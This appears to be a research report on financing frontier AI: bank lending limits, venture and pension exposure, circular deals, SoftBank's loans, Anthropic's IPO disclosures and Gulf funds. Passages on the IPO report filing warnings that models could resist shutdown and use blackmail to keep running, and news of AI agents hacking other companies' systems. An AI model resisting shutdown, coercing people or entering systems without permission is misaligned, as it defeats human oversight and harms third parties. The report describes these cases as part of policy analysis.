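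### The Oracle loans and limits on a single borrower

Banks have already run short of capacity to lend to one AI company, Oracle. eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that banks lent heavily to build data centers for Oracle's roughly $300 billion partnership with OpenAI. They planned to sell parts of the loans to other investors, as they normally do, but many buyers already had as much exposure to Oracle as they could take. Press reports put one group of these loans at about $38 billion.

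The unsold loans count against the banks' limits on lending to a single company. A national bank with $100 billion of capital may generally lend one borrower $15 billion, so at least three such banks would be needed to hold $38 billion, and they would then have little or no room for Oracle's next project. Banks' internal limits are often lower. Lending to separate vehicles does not always avoid the legal limit, because American rules can treat several borrowers as one if their loans depend on the same source of repayment and the borrowers have no other income that could repay the loans.

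Nonbank lenders also limit how much they lend to one company. If a credit fund has $20 billion and may put 5% of it into one company, it can lend $1 billion against Oracle's rent. Replacing $38 billion of bank loans would take 38 funds of that size, none of them already exposed to Oracle. The leveraged loans of 2014 were much easier to place because they were smaller and went to hundreds of companies in different industries. A fund that had reached its limit on one company could buy another's debt.

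But price may have been part of the difficulty. If buyers want one percentage point more interest than a five-year loan pays, the bank can sell the loan at a discount of roughly 4%. On $38 billion, that would cost the banks about $1.5 billion, and some may prefer to wait. Nonbanks did buy very large amounts of debt that depended on a single tenant when the terms suited them. They did so in the Hyperion deal and, even without a guarantee, in the junior part of the Anthropic deal.

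eMarketer expects private credit funds, insurers and other nonbanks to hold more of these loans in future, while banks concentrate on arranging them. If so, the Oracle loans show a delay and a rise in cost rather than a permanent loss of credit. A delay can still matter to a laboratory that needs a data center by a certain date.

### How banks transfer the risk and keep the loan

A bank that can't sell a loan can use a synthetic risk transfer to pass on part of the potential losses. Investors agree to cover the first losses on a group of loans in return for regular payments, and the loans stay on the bank's books.

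Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of data-center loans and needs $1 billion of capital against them. A credit fund deposits $1 billion to cover the first $1 billion of losses, and the bank pays the fund 10% a year, or $100 million. The remaining $9 billion is much safer, and the capital rules might treat it as one-fifth as risky as before. The bank then needs only $180 million of capital. The $820 million freed could support another $8.2 billion of loans.

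Risk transfers therefore weaken a capital charge without moving the loan to a nonbank. If a supervisor doubled the charge on data-center loans, the bank in the example could buy protection and still need less capital than it did at the start. Risk transfers are less useful for avoiding a limit on lending to one borrower, since the bank still owns the loan and may have to count it in full.

The protection may also depend on whether other banks lent to the fund. If the fund borrowed half of its $1 billion deposit from a second bank, some of the risk would have returned to the banking system. Barr argues that banks and nonbanks are now so closely connected that supervisors should deal with unsafe practices at nonbanks directly instead of loosening the rules for banks. A higher capital charge on banks' loans to funds would also reduce leakage, because it would cost funds more to finance the loans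 they take over from banks.

### What the largest banks have at stake

The Federal Reserve's estimate of nearly $1 trillion is an upper limit on the exposure of the largest American bank holding companies to AI. It includes credit to utilities and private credit funds, much of which is unrelated to AI, and loans to technology companies that could repay them from other businesses.

Even so, the exposure is large compared with the banks' capital. If $60 billion is 6% of the capital the eight largest banks must hold, their total requirement is about $1 trillion, roughly the same as the exposure. A 5% loss on the exposure would cost about $50 billion, or 5% of that capital. Banks could survive this, but they would probably lend less afterwards, both to AI companies and to other borrowers.

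A loss like that would restrict credit differently from a rule. When supervisors tightened their treatment of leveraged loans in 2014, nonbanks were willing to lend because they still expected the borrowers to repay. If banks cut back because data centers are losing money, credit funds will have seen the same losses, and funds that rely on bank credit may lose some of it at the same time. Irani and colleagues found that nonbanks with fragile funding were less likely to renew loans. Replacement rates measured in calm markets would then greatly overstate how much of the lost bank lending nonbanks would replace.

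### A range for the replacement term

The table gives estimates of the fraction of lost bank credit that borrowers could not replace within a year. No one has measured this fraction for AI companies, so these estimates are judgments based on the British and American evidence and on the recent AI deals.

| Borrower and situation | Fraction that cannot be replaced | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler other than Oracle | 0–0.1 | It can sell bonds or use its own cash |
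| Vehicle with a strong tenant | 0.1–0.4 | Insurers and funds want the debt, but many limit their exposure to one tenant |
| Neocloud with weaker customers | 0.2–0.6 | Other lenders charge more, and some projects would lose money at that price |
| Neocloud or vehicle when credit funds also retreat | 0.6–0.9 | Only rich customers, chip makers and shareholders are left |

In the British study, foreign branches alone replaced a third of the lending that banks cut. For a rule that affects only banks, this supports an upper limit of about two-thirds on the share of the cut that other lenders don't replace. AI borrowers have other sources of credit too, so 0.6 is a cautious maximum. The minimum for neoclouds is less certain. Nonbanks readily took over leveraged loans after 2014, which suggests that most of the money could be replaced, but the trouble with the Oracle loans makes full replacement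 within a year unlikely.

After two or three years the fractions would probably be lower, because credit funds could raise money specifically for these loans, as long as their investors still wanted to own AI debt.

Suppose banks directly fund 40% of a neocloud's spending, and supervisors issue guidance that cuts this lending by 38%. Calem and colleagues' main estimate implies a fall of that size in risky loans if banks' total lending stayed the same. With a replacement term of 0.2 to 0.6, the neocloud's spending would fall by 3% to 9%. If supervisors banned the loans altogether, it would fall by 8% to 24%, more likely near the top of that range because other lenders would have much more to replace.

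The effect on a frontier developer would be smaller. If the guidance reduced CoreWeave's deliveries to OpenAI by 9%, OpenAI would lose less than 1% of its computing, because its contract with CoreWeave covers only about 9% of the total.

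## Venture investors and the regulated institutions behind them

OpenAI would lose little computing power if banks lent less to CoreWeave, but it also depends on shareholders, whose money paid for most of its spending in 2025. Some of that money comes from pension funds, insurers and other regulated institutions. An institution is indirectly exposed to a developer when it invests in a fund that owns part of the developer.

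The institution's exposure is usually small. In August 2025 the investment firm Dragoneer put $2.8 billion into OpenAI, which made OpenAI roughly 10% of its funds, according to Fortune (2025). A teachers' pension fund with $100 billion of assets and $500 million in those funds would have had about $50 million in OpenAI, or 0.05% of its assets. That is too little to concern a supervisor whose job is to protect the teachers' pensions.

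### How a venture fund holds its investors' money

Venture funds buy shares in young companies, and growth funds buy into larger ones that already have substantial revenue. Both are usually partnerships in which the manager, or general partner, chooses the investments and the investors are limited partners. Each limited partner promises a sum, called its commitment, and pays it in installments when the manager requests money through a capital call. A typical fund makes new investments for about five years and lasts ten, often with extensions.

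Suppose a pension fund commits $100 million to a venture fund in January 2025 and the manager calls a fifth of it each year. By the end of 2026 the pension fund has paid $40 million. If a rule then bans new commitments, the manager can still call the other $60 million through 2029, so the rule would first affect the manager's next fund. Popular managers raise a new fund every two or three years, so the delay may be much shorter than ten years.

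A limited partner in a venture fund can't tell the manager to avoid OpenAI. The partnership agreement leaves that choice to the manager, and a limited partner that helps run the fund can lose its protection from the fund's debts. It generally can't withdraw early, and if it misses a capital call it may forfeit part of its stake. It can sell the stake to another investor, normally with the manager's consent and often at a discount, but the developer keeps the money the fund paid for its shares.

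Some fund agreements excuse a limited partner from any investment that the law forbids it to make. A law that barred pension funds from owning AI developers could therefore affect commitments they have already made, which a law against new commitments would not. The fund's manager could still ask the other partners to pay more.

### Who paid for the large rounds

OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Three companies agreed to provide $110 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026): Amazon $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion each. Individuals investing through banks provided at least $3 billion, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

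That leaves less than $9 billion for everyone else. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding*, gives a long list of these investors without individual amounts. It includes the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, accounts that T. Rowe Price advises, funds affiliated with BlackRock, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor.

Anthropic relied much more on institutional investors. In February, it raised $30 billion in a round led by the investment firm Coatue and GIC, one of Singapore's state investors (Anthropic, 2026). The bank JPMorganChase also invested directly. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, of which $15 billion had been committed previously (GIC, 2026). That $15 billion came from hyperscalers, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to Entarabi's *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion in Series H Funding at $965 Billion Valuation*.

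| Investors | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers and chip makers | At least $80 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional | $15 billion |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | None |
| Individuals through banks | More than $3 billion | Not disclosed |
| Funds, asset managers, state investors and others | Less than $9 billion | About $50 billion |
| Total | $122 billion | $65 billion |

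Anthropic named many of its May investors but not how much each invested. They include Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which run mutual funds and manage pension money, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor. xAI gave similarly little detail in January, when it announced a $20 billion round from investors including Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign fund and Nvidia. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, a listed company.

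The lists also don't show whose money a venture firm used. University endowments and public pension funds are common limited partners, but venture firms rarely name them. California requires its public pension funds to disclose how much they commit to each private fund, but lets them keep that fund's holdings confidential. As a result, nobody outside the funds can calculate how much of OpenAI is held for American pensioners.

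For a rough estimate, suppose American pension funds, insurers, endowments and mutual funds supplied half of the last group's money in each round. They would have provided about $4.5 billion to OpenAI, less than 4% of its round, and $25 billion to Anthropic, or 38%. If a rule had kept all of them out and other investors had replaced half of their money, OpenAI would have raised about 2% less and Anthropic 19% less.

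Other investors might have replaced much more than half of the American pension money. Fortune, citing the New York Times, reported that investors had wanted five times as many shares as OpenAI offered in its August 2025 round. With that much demand, OpenAI could have filled the round without any American pension money. Replacing it would be harder in a downturn, when a laboratory may have trouble finding any buyers.

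Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, so it no longer needs private rounds to raise equity. A rule on venture funds would now matter more to OpenAI and younger laboratories than to Anthropic.

### What the investors' legal duties could require

Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, courts judge the prudence of private employers' pension managers mainly by how they reached a decision, so a careful manager can lose money on AI without breaking the law. The Department of Labor could tell managers to examine AI valuations more closely or to count their indirect holdings in the same few companies. In 2022 it similarly urged retirement plans to take extreme care before offering cryptocurrency, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

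These duties often don't extend to the managers of venture funds. A fund's manager does not owe them when picking companies if private pension plans and similar investors hold less than 25% of every class of the fund's shares, or if the fund qualifies for a separate venture capital exemption. For example, the pension manager must be prudent in choosing Dragoneer, but Dragoneer need not apply the Act's standard when it invests in OpenAI.

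Public pension funds follow state law instead, and a state legislature can go further than the Department of Labor. In 2015 California ordered its two largest public pension funds to sell their investments in companies that mine coal for power stations, as long as selling was consistent with their duties to pensioners. That law covers only publicly issued shares and debt, so a similarly worded law for AI would not cover a pension fund's stake in a private laboratory held through a venture fund. It would also bind only one state's funds.

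The AI Now Institute proposes forced sales of data-center securities, but it is unclear whether the proposal would cover a stake in an AI lab that rents its computing power.

State rules already make shares and venture funds expensive for life insurers to hold. The basic capital charge, before adjustments, is about $30 for every $100 invested, compared with about $1 for a bond rated A−. If states raised the charge to $45, the extra $15 would cost the insurer about $1 a year, using the 12% and 5% costs of money from the earlier examples. An insurer that hopes to earn 20% a year from a laboratory's shares might well accept that cost.

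University endowments face no capital charge. Almost every state requires them to invest prudently and leaves enforcement largely to its attorney general. Mutual funds have the clearest numerical limit, a 15% cap on illiquid investments, which normally include shares of private laboratories. A fund at the cap can't buy more of these shares.

### How circular financing avoids these institutions

Amazon and Nvidia could fund their part of OpenAI's round without a pension fund's money. In this kind of circular financing, a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales, and sometimes little cash changes hands. Lee (2026) writes in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by last year, reportedly with a significant portion in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI used the credits to train models, and Microsoft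 recorded the usage as revenue.

Suppose a cloud company gives a laboratory credits for computing that would otherwise have cost it $10 billion, and receives shares in return. If supplying the computing costs the cloud company $6 billion, it gives up that amount plus whatever it could have earned from other customers. No bank has made a loan and no limited partner has paid money into a fund, so capital charges and pension duties don't apply to any step. The cloud company's own board can approve the deal.

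The Federal Reserve's figure of more than $100 billion for such investments in laboratories and cloud start-ups looks plausible. Amazon and Nvidia promised OpenAI $45 billion in March, excluding the conditional part of Amazon's investment. Adding Microsoft's $13 billion and the $15 billion in Anthropic's May round brings the total to $73 billion from only a few deals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia's equity portfolio alone is worth nearly $100 billion, but this is a market value and includes other kinds of company.

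Announced investments can be larger than the actual ones. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's chips. Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* points out that this was a letter of intent, and that the investment reported in 2026 was $30 billion. It also describes an October study in which the International Monetary Fund examined 14 of the largest circular deals in the United States and warned that the ties between these companies could amplify market shocks.

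Lee argues that circular deals make demand for computing look larger than it is, and wants the SEC to make cloud providers report how much of their revenue comes from companies they have invested in. This disclosure would help shareholders judge a provider's growth. It might lower the provider's share price, but it would not stop the provider from investing. Lee also says some of the demand is real, and OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025 supports this.

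Financial conditions can still affect supplier money indirectly. Amazon's conditional $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A weak stock market could delay the listing, and OpenAI would then not receive the money unless it reached the milestone. Suppliers may also invest less if their own cash runs short. Barr, quoted by Richter, expects that the smaller firms will eventually have to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers.

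### How SoftBank borrowed to invest in OpenAI

SoftBank is harder to classify because it buys OpenAI shares partly with money borrowed from banks. SoftBank owes the banks principal and interest, but OpenAI has nothing to repay.

In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to replace with longer-term money. The Tech Portal's *SoftBank borrows $40Bn to expand its stake in OpenAI* (2026) lists the arrangers as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG. SoftBank then paid OpenAI $10 billion in each of April, July and October. These payments brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

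SoftBank drew $30 billion of the bridge loan and repaid it by September 15. In the quarter to September it raised $56.5 billion in new money, including $18 billion from bonds, an $11.9 billion term loan and a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that around 20 banks joined the term loan. They lent an average of about $600 million each, so limits on lending to a single borrower probably would not have stopped many of them from joining.

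The $10 billion loan shows how lenders can object to a risk without lending less. An earlier version stalled, and SoftBank reopened talks by offering the banks a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The banks had apparently wanted more security than OpenAI's shares. Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake* describes the final loan as backed by the shares, but Observer reports in more detail that SoftBank did not pledge them. The lenders have cash collateral and the guarantee. If OpenAI's value falls sharply, SoftBank must provide more cash or repay early.

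Higher interest alone would probably not have deterred SoftBank. The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* reports that the rate under discussion was about 7.9%. At that rate, borrowing $30 billion would cost about $2.4 billion a year, and two more percentage points would add $600 million a year. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, $45 billion more than it had paid by then. The gain is unrealized, but an investor who believes in it has little reason to give up the deal to avoid that extra interest.

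A ban on bank loans for buying shares in AI developers could have mattered more. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation U already limits bank loans that are used to buy listed shares and secured by listed shares, generally to half the value of the security. OpenAI is not listed, so the cap does not apply to a loan for buying its shares, even if the loan is secured by SoftBank's listed shares in the chip designer Arm. A new rule would have to cover private companies, and Japan would need a similar rule for its own banks.

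If such a ban had been in place from March and SoftBank had raised only the $18 billion of bonds, it would have been $12 billion short of what it had promised OpenAI. That is about 10% of OpenAI's round, and more than the combined contribution of all the funds, asset managers and state investors in the table. But SoftBank could probably have raised much of the $12 billion by selling assets. It had sold its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October 2025, and its Arm shares now support a $25 billion loan facility.

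A fall in AI valuations would be more dangerous for SoftBank than a rule on banks alone. SoftBank's debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings in September, by its own adjusted measure, and its policy is to keep that ratio below 25% in normal times. If its debt stayed the same, the ratio would reach 25% if its holdings lost about 36% of their value. SoftBank might then have to sell shares to satisfy its lenders instead of investing in OpenAI. In March, S&P gave SoftBank's credit rating a negative outlook because so much of the company's money was in OpenAI.

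SoftBank has now made all three payments, so OpenAI would keep that money even if SoftBank faced new limits on its borrowing, but those limits could affect the data centers SoftBank has promised. In August, 17 subsidiaries of SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group, signed 20-year leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity. If SoftBank had trouble borrowing, OpenAI could receive some of that capacity late or have to find another company to build it.

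## What securities law can ask of listed AI developers

American securities law required Anthropic to publish its accounts and describe the risks of its business before it could hold its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Disclosure rules, which require companies to give investors information, are a much weaker tool than a power to grant or refuse permission. The American drug regulator, for example, lets a company sell a new medicine only after deciding that it is safe and effective. The SEC checks whether a company has given investors the information the law requires, but does not judge whether its products are safe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has approved or disapproved the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

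### From confidential draft to trading

An American offering usually goes through five steps:

1. The company sends the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, which contains the prospectus for investors. Anthropic did this on June 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
2. SEC staff send comments, and the company corrects or explains its draft. The SEC publishes these letters at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so outsiders could not see in November whether its staff had asked Anthropic about dangerous models.
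3. The company files publicly, at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic filed on October 26 and announced a price range on November 10, exactly 15 days later.
4. The SEC declares the registration effective, and the company can then complete its sales. Anthropic set its final price on November 18, and trading began the next day.
5. The listed company continues to publish annual and interim reports, along with prompt notices of certain major events.

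The SEC can refuse or suspend a registration that is incomplete or misleading. But if a company accurately described a reckless plan, the SEC could not block the offering on the ground that the plan was reckless.

Some important information appeared only in amendments. On November 2, Anthropic added its third-quarter accounts and new text about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models improve. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors learned about two weeks before the sale that AI might soon be speeding up Anthropic's research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

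Notices of major events may miss some AI incidents. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule gave companies four business days to report a material incident, but it covers only threats to a company's own systems or data. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked other companies this year. A listed developer would not necessarily have to report such an attack within four business days, although staying silent could be illegal if doing so made an earlier statement misleading.

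### Materiality and liability

Much of disclosure law depends on whether a fact is material. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh its probability against the size of its effect on the company.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of an accident that would make Anthropic's shares worthless. At the offering price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the expected loss to shareholders would be $30 billion, which is clearly material. The expected loss to shareholders would be the same if the accident also killed a million people, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. The State of AI similarly argues that materiality standards and the rules around them assume the worst outcome is financial.

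Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains a material false statement or leaves out a material fact it should have included. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. For statements made after the offering, investors usually have to prove the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

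If Anthropic had hidden a safety problem and its shares fell from the $83 offering price to $53, a buyer could claim up to $30 a share. For all 980 million shares in the offering, the maximum would be $29.4 billion. The actual sum would probably be much smaller, because buyers must show that their shares came from the offering, and the company can deduct losses that had another cause.

Warnings also protect the company, because investors can't easily claim that it concealed a danger it described at length. But the protection may fail if a company writes that something *could* happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, which had presented security failures as a future risk after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data on Google+, its social network.

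### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models could resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation and gain access to other organisations' systems (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that models used to build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

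Anthropic regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a related warning that Anthropic may discover some capabilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

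Anthropic also said that a catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, to cover. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic may be unable to get some AI coverage on reasonable terms or at all, and insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI. An insurer that covered such a catastrophe would have a reason to inspect Anthropic's precautions and charge more if they were poor. Without insurance, shareholders bear the losses first, and victims bear whatever the company can't pay.

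The newsletter thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any further slowing to apply across the industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

On the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader promise that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires. Shareholders would have trouble enforcing this because courts usually treat general promises as too vague to sue over. Shareholders would also need to have lost money, and breaking a promise to go slowly might well raise the share price.

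Commentators disagree about whether the warnings were strong enough. thezvi argues that Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September one of Anthropic's researchers put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. According to The State of AI, repeating its researchers' language in the filing would give Anthropic's opponents a signed admission that its main product may be catastrophic, while milder language would mean that its own staff were publicly contradicting the filing.

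### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic shareholders who found the risks unacceptable could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the company's seven founders on a proposal such as delaying a model. The founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although they own only about 10% of the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders' share lapses only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days and a further 450-day transition has passed (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

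The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it gives public shareholders no way to act if the founders are not up to the job. The same arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want Anthropic to move faster. Which effect matters more depends on what the founders and the trust decide.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Someone harmed by one of its models could sue Anthropic for the injury, but not for neglecting its public purpose.

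### The November share sale

Anthropic's warnings did not stop investors from buying. The company first planned an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for at most $64.4 billion. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion, or 26% more. About $2 billion of that was for shares the founders sold, so Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees.

Anthropic raised another $26 billion by privately selling shares at the offering price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. These Class N shares normally carry no votes. They were not part of the registered offering, and the buyers did not have to promise the underwriters to hold them for a set period, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

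The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, although the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. Investors may still have allowed for the risks when deciding what to pay, since news of rogue agents and warnings from researchers had been circulating for months.

Index funds buy the shares in an index regardless of what the prospectus says, so no warning would have affected their purchases. The analytics firm Intropic expects these funds to buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*.

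### How disclosure could restrain a developer

Underwriters have a strong financial reason to question a developer before it lists. The banks in Anthropic's offering shared a $550 million fee. A bank that underwrote a tenth of the shares would earn about $55 million if the banks split the fee proportionally, but it could be liable for up to $8.1 billion if the prospectus were misleading and the bank had not investigated properly. It would therefore want evidence for what Anthropic wrote about its safeguards, but it would have no comparable reason to demand better safeguards.

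Auditors concentrate on the accounts. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit or accident when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. An auditor could insist that a developer record the expected cost of a lawsuit over a hacking incident, but a catastrophe that is merely possible would not appear as a liability on the balance sheet.

Securities lawsuits probably don't cost enough to change how a very large developer is funded. The Enron settlements, among the largest in a securities case, came to about $7.2 billion, or 7% of what Anthropic and its founders raised in November. Smaller developers would find such a sum much harder to pay.

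A fall in the share price takes no cash from the company. If Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth from their first-day close, it would have to sell about 257 million shares instead of 206 million to raise another $20 billion. The extra 51 million are only 0.3% of its roughly 18 billion shares. A collapse would matter more, because Anthropic might then be unable to sell new shares at all and would find it harder to pay employees with them.

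Disclosure could restrain developers more by informing regulators, customers and lenders, who can all read the filing and have other powers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who expects failures by autonomous models to hurt investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. A customer that learned of an undisclosed failure might also cancel its contract, which would directly reduce Anthropic's revenue.

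So far, securities law has done much more to help Anthropic raise money than to limit its spending. Listing has already brought the company a lot of capital, with the November sale raising about three-quarters as much as it had raised in its whole history up to June. Amodei also said he hopes the company will reach an investment-grade credit rating and borrow.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion at first in its June listing and about $86 billion in the end, presumably because the underwriters used their option to sell more shares. The price rose from $135 to more than $200, fell to about $108 and had returned to roughly $135 by November 19. SpaceX kept its money throughout.

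Investors have less reason to focus on AI in SpaceX's reports than in Anthropic's, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. A safety failure that would be material to a stand-alone laboratory might be too small to be material to the whole group. The same applies to Google's AI research inside Alphabet.

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June but has not filed publicly. It said at the time that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to list, citing the work required on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

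Money may also have influenced the decision. Months earlier, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027. Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion, and SpaceX's falling share price worried his advisers. OpenAI was considering the delay before the summer's safety incidents, so the incidents can't have caused it, although they may have confirmed it.

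By waiting, OpenAI also avoids, for now, having to describe its July attack on Hugging Face in a prospectus. California sued OpenAI over that attack in November. The delay may hold up the conditional part of Amazon's investment, but OpenAI's finance chief said the March funding round gave the company flexibility. A developer can avoid a disclosure rule more easily when it can raise very large sums privately.

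### Evidence from mines and carbon emissions

Mandatory disclosure has changed companies' behaviour in other industries. In 2010 Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, and found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. A government agency was already publishing the records, so the rule probably worked because more people paid attention to them.

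Britain began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that the affected companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of similar European companies.

In both cases companies had to publish numbers that readers could compare from year to year. Anthropic's risk factors mostly describe what might happen, so next year's version will not show whether its models have become safer. The SEC could ask for something closer to the mine records, such as the number of times a developer's models entered outside systems without permission. A developer might then prevent more incidents, but it might also look for them less carefully, since undetected incidents would not be counted.

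Even an effective rule of this kind would probably not slow frontier development much. Labour productivity at the affected mines fell by about 0.9%. If a similar rule slowed a laboratory's research by the same proportion, a model that takes six months to develop would arrive less than two days late.

The SEC would also face legal and political obstacles. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down part of its rule on minerals from conflict zones because that part forced companies to make certain statements about their products. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in 2025. A requirement to count incidents might survive more easily than one that made developers call their models dangerous.

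### Developers outside the disclosure rules

The SEC's reporting rules cover only some frontier developers, and they cover those unevenly.

| Developer | Status | What the SEC can require |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq | Reports focused on an AI business |
| xAI, Google and Meta | Listed themselves or part of a listed group | Reports on the whole company |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft | No regular public reports until it lists |
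| Alibaba | Shares in New York and Hong Kong | Annual reports under lighter rules for foreign companies |
| Z.AI | Shares in Hong Kong | No regular reports; Hong Kong sets the rules |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | No regular reports |

Private companies must not deceive people who buy their shares in the United States, but they can give those buyers information without publishing it. A large private company generally has to start reporting publicly once its shareholder register lists 2,000 people or institutions. OpenAI can stay below that number for a long time, because a fund with thousands of investors usually counts as one shareholder, and most shares that employees receive as pay do not count.

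A laboratory wholly owned by a government has no outside shareholders to inform. The SEC could require disclosures from it only if it sold shares or bonds to American investors, and it would not need to if the government had enough money to fund it.

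## Gulf sovereign funds and AI

A government that can afford to fund its own AI laboratory can also buy stakes in foreign ones. Gulf states made $126 billion of sovereign investments in 2025, nearly half the worldwide total, according to the Financial Times article *How the Iran war put billions of Gulf-backed dealmaking in doubt*.

Sovereign capital is state-owned money that a country's rulers or their appointees decide how to spend. Gulf funds supplement their oil and gas income with investment returns, borrowing and assets from their governments. Saudi Arabia, for example, has transferred shares in Aramco, the state oil company, to its Public Investment Fund (PIF).

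The people who approve the spending are often members of the ruling family. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs MGX (state news agency, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026*, 2026).

Bank capital rules don't apply to Gulf sovereign funds because the funds have no depositors to protect. They also owe no pensions to named individuals, so no law like ERISA, the US pension law, governs what they buy. A private fund that earns too little will struggle to raise its next fund. Gulf funds also want to make money, but their governments can accept a low return if an investment brings them chips, skills or influence.

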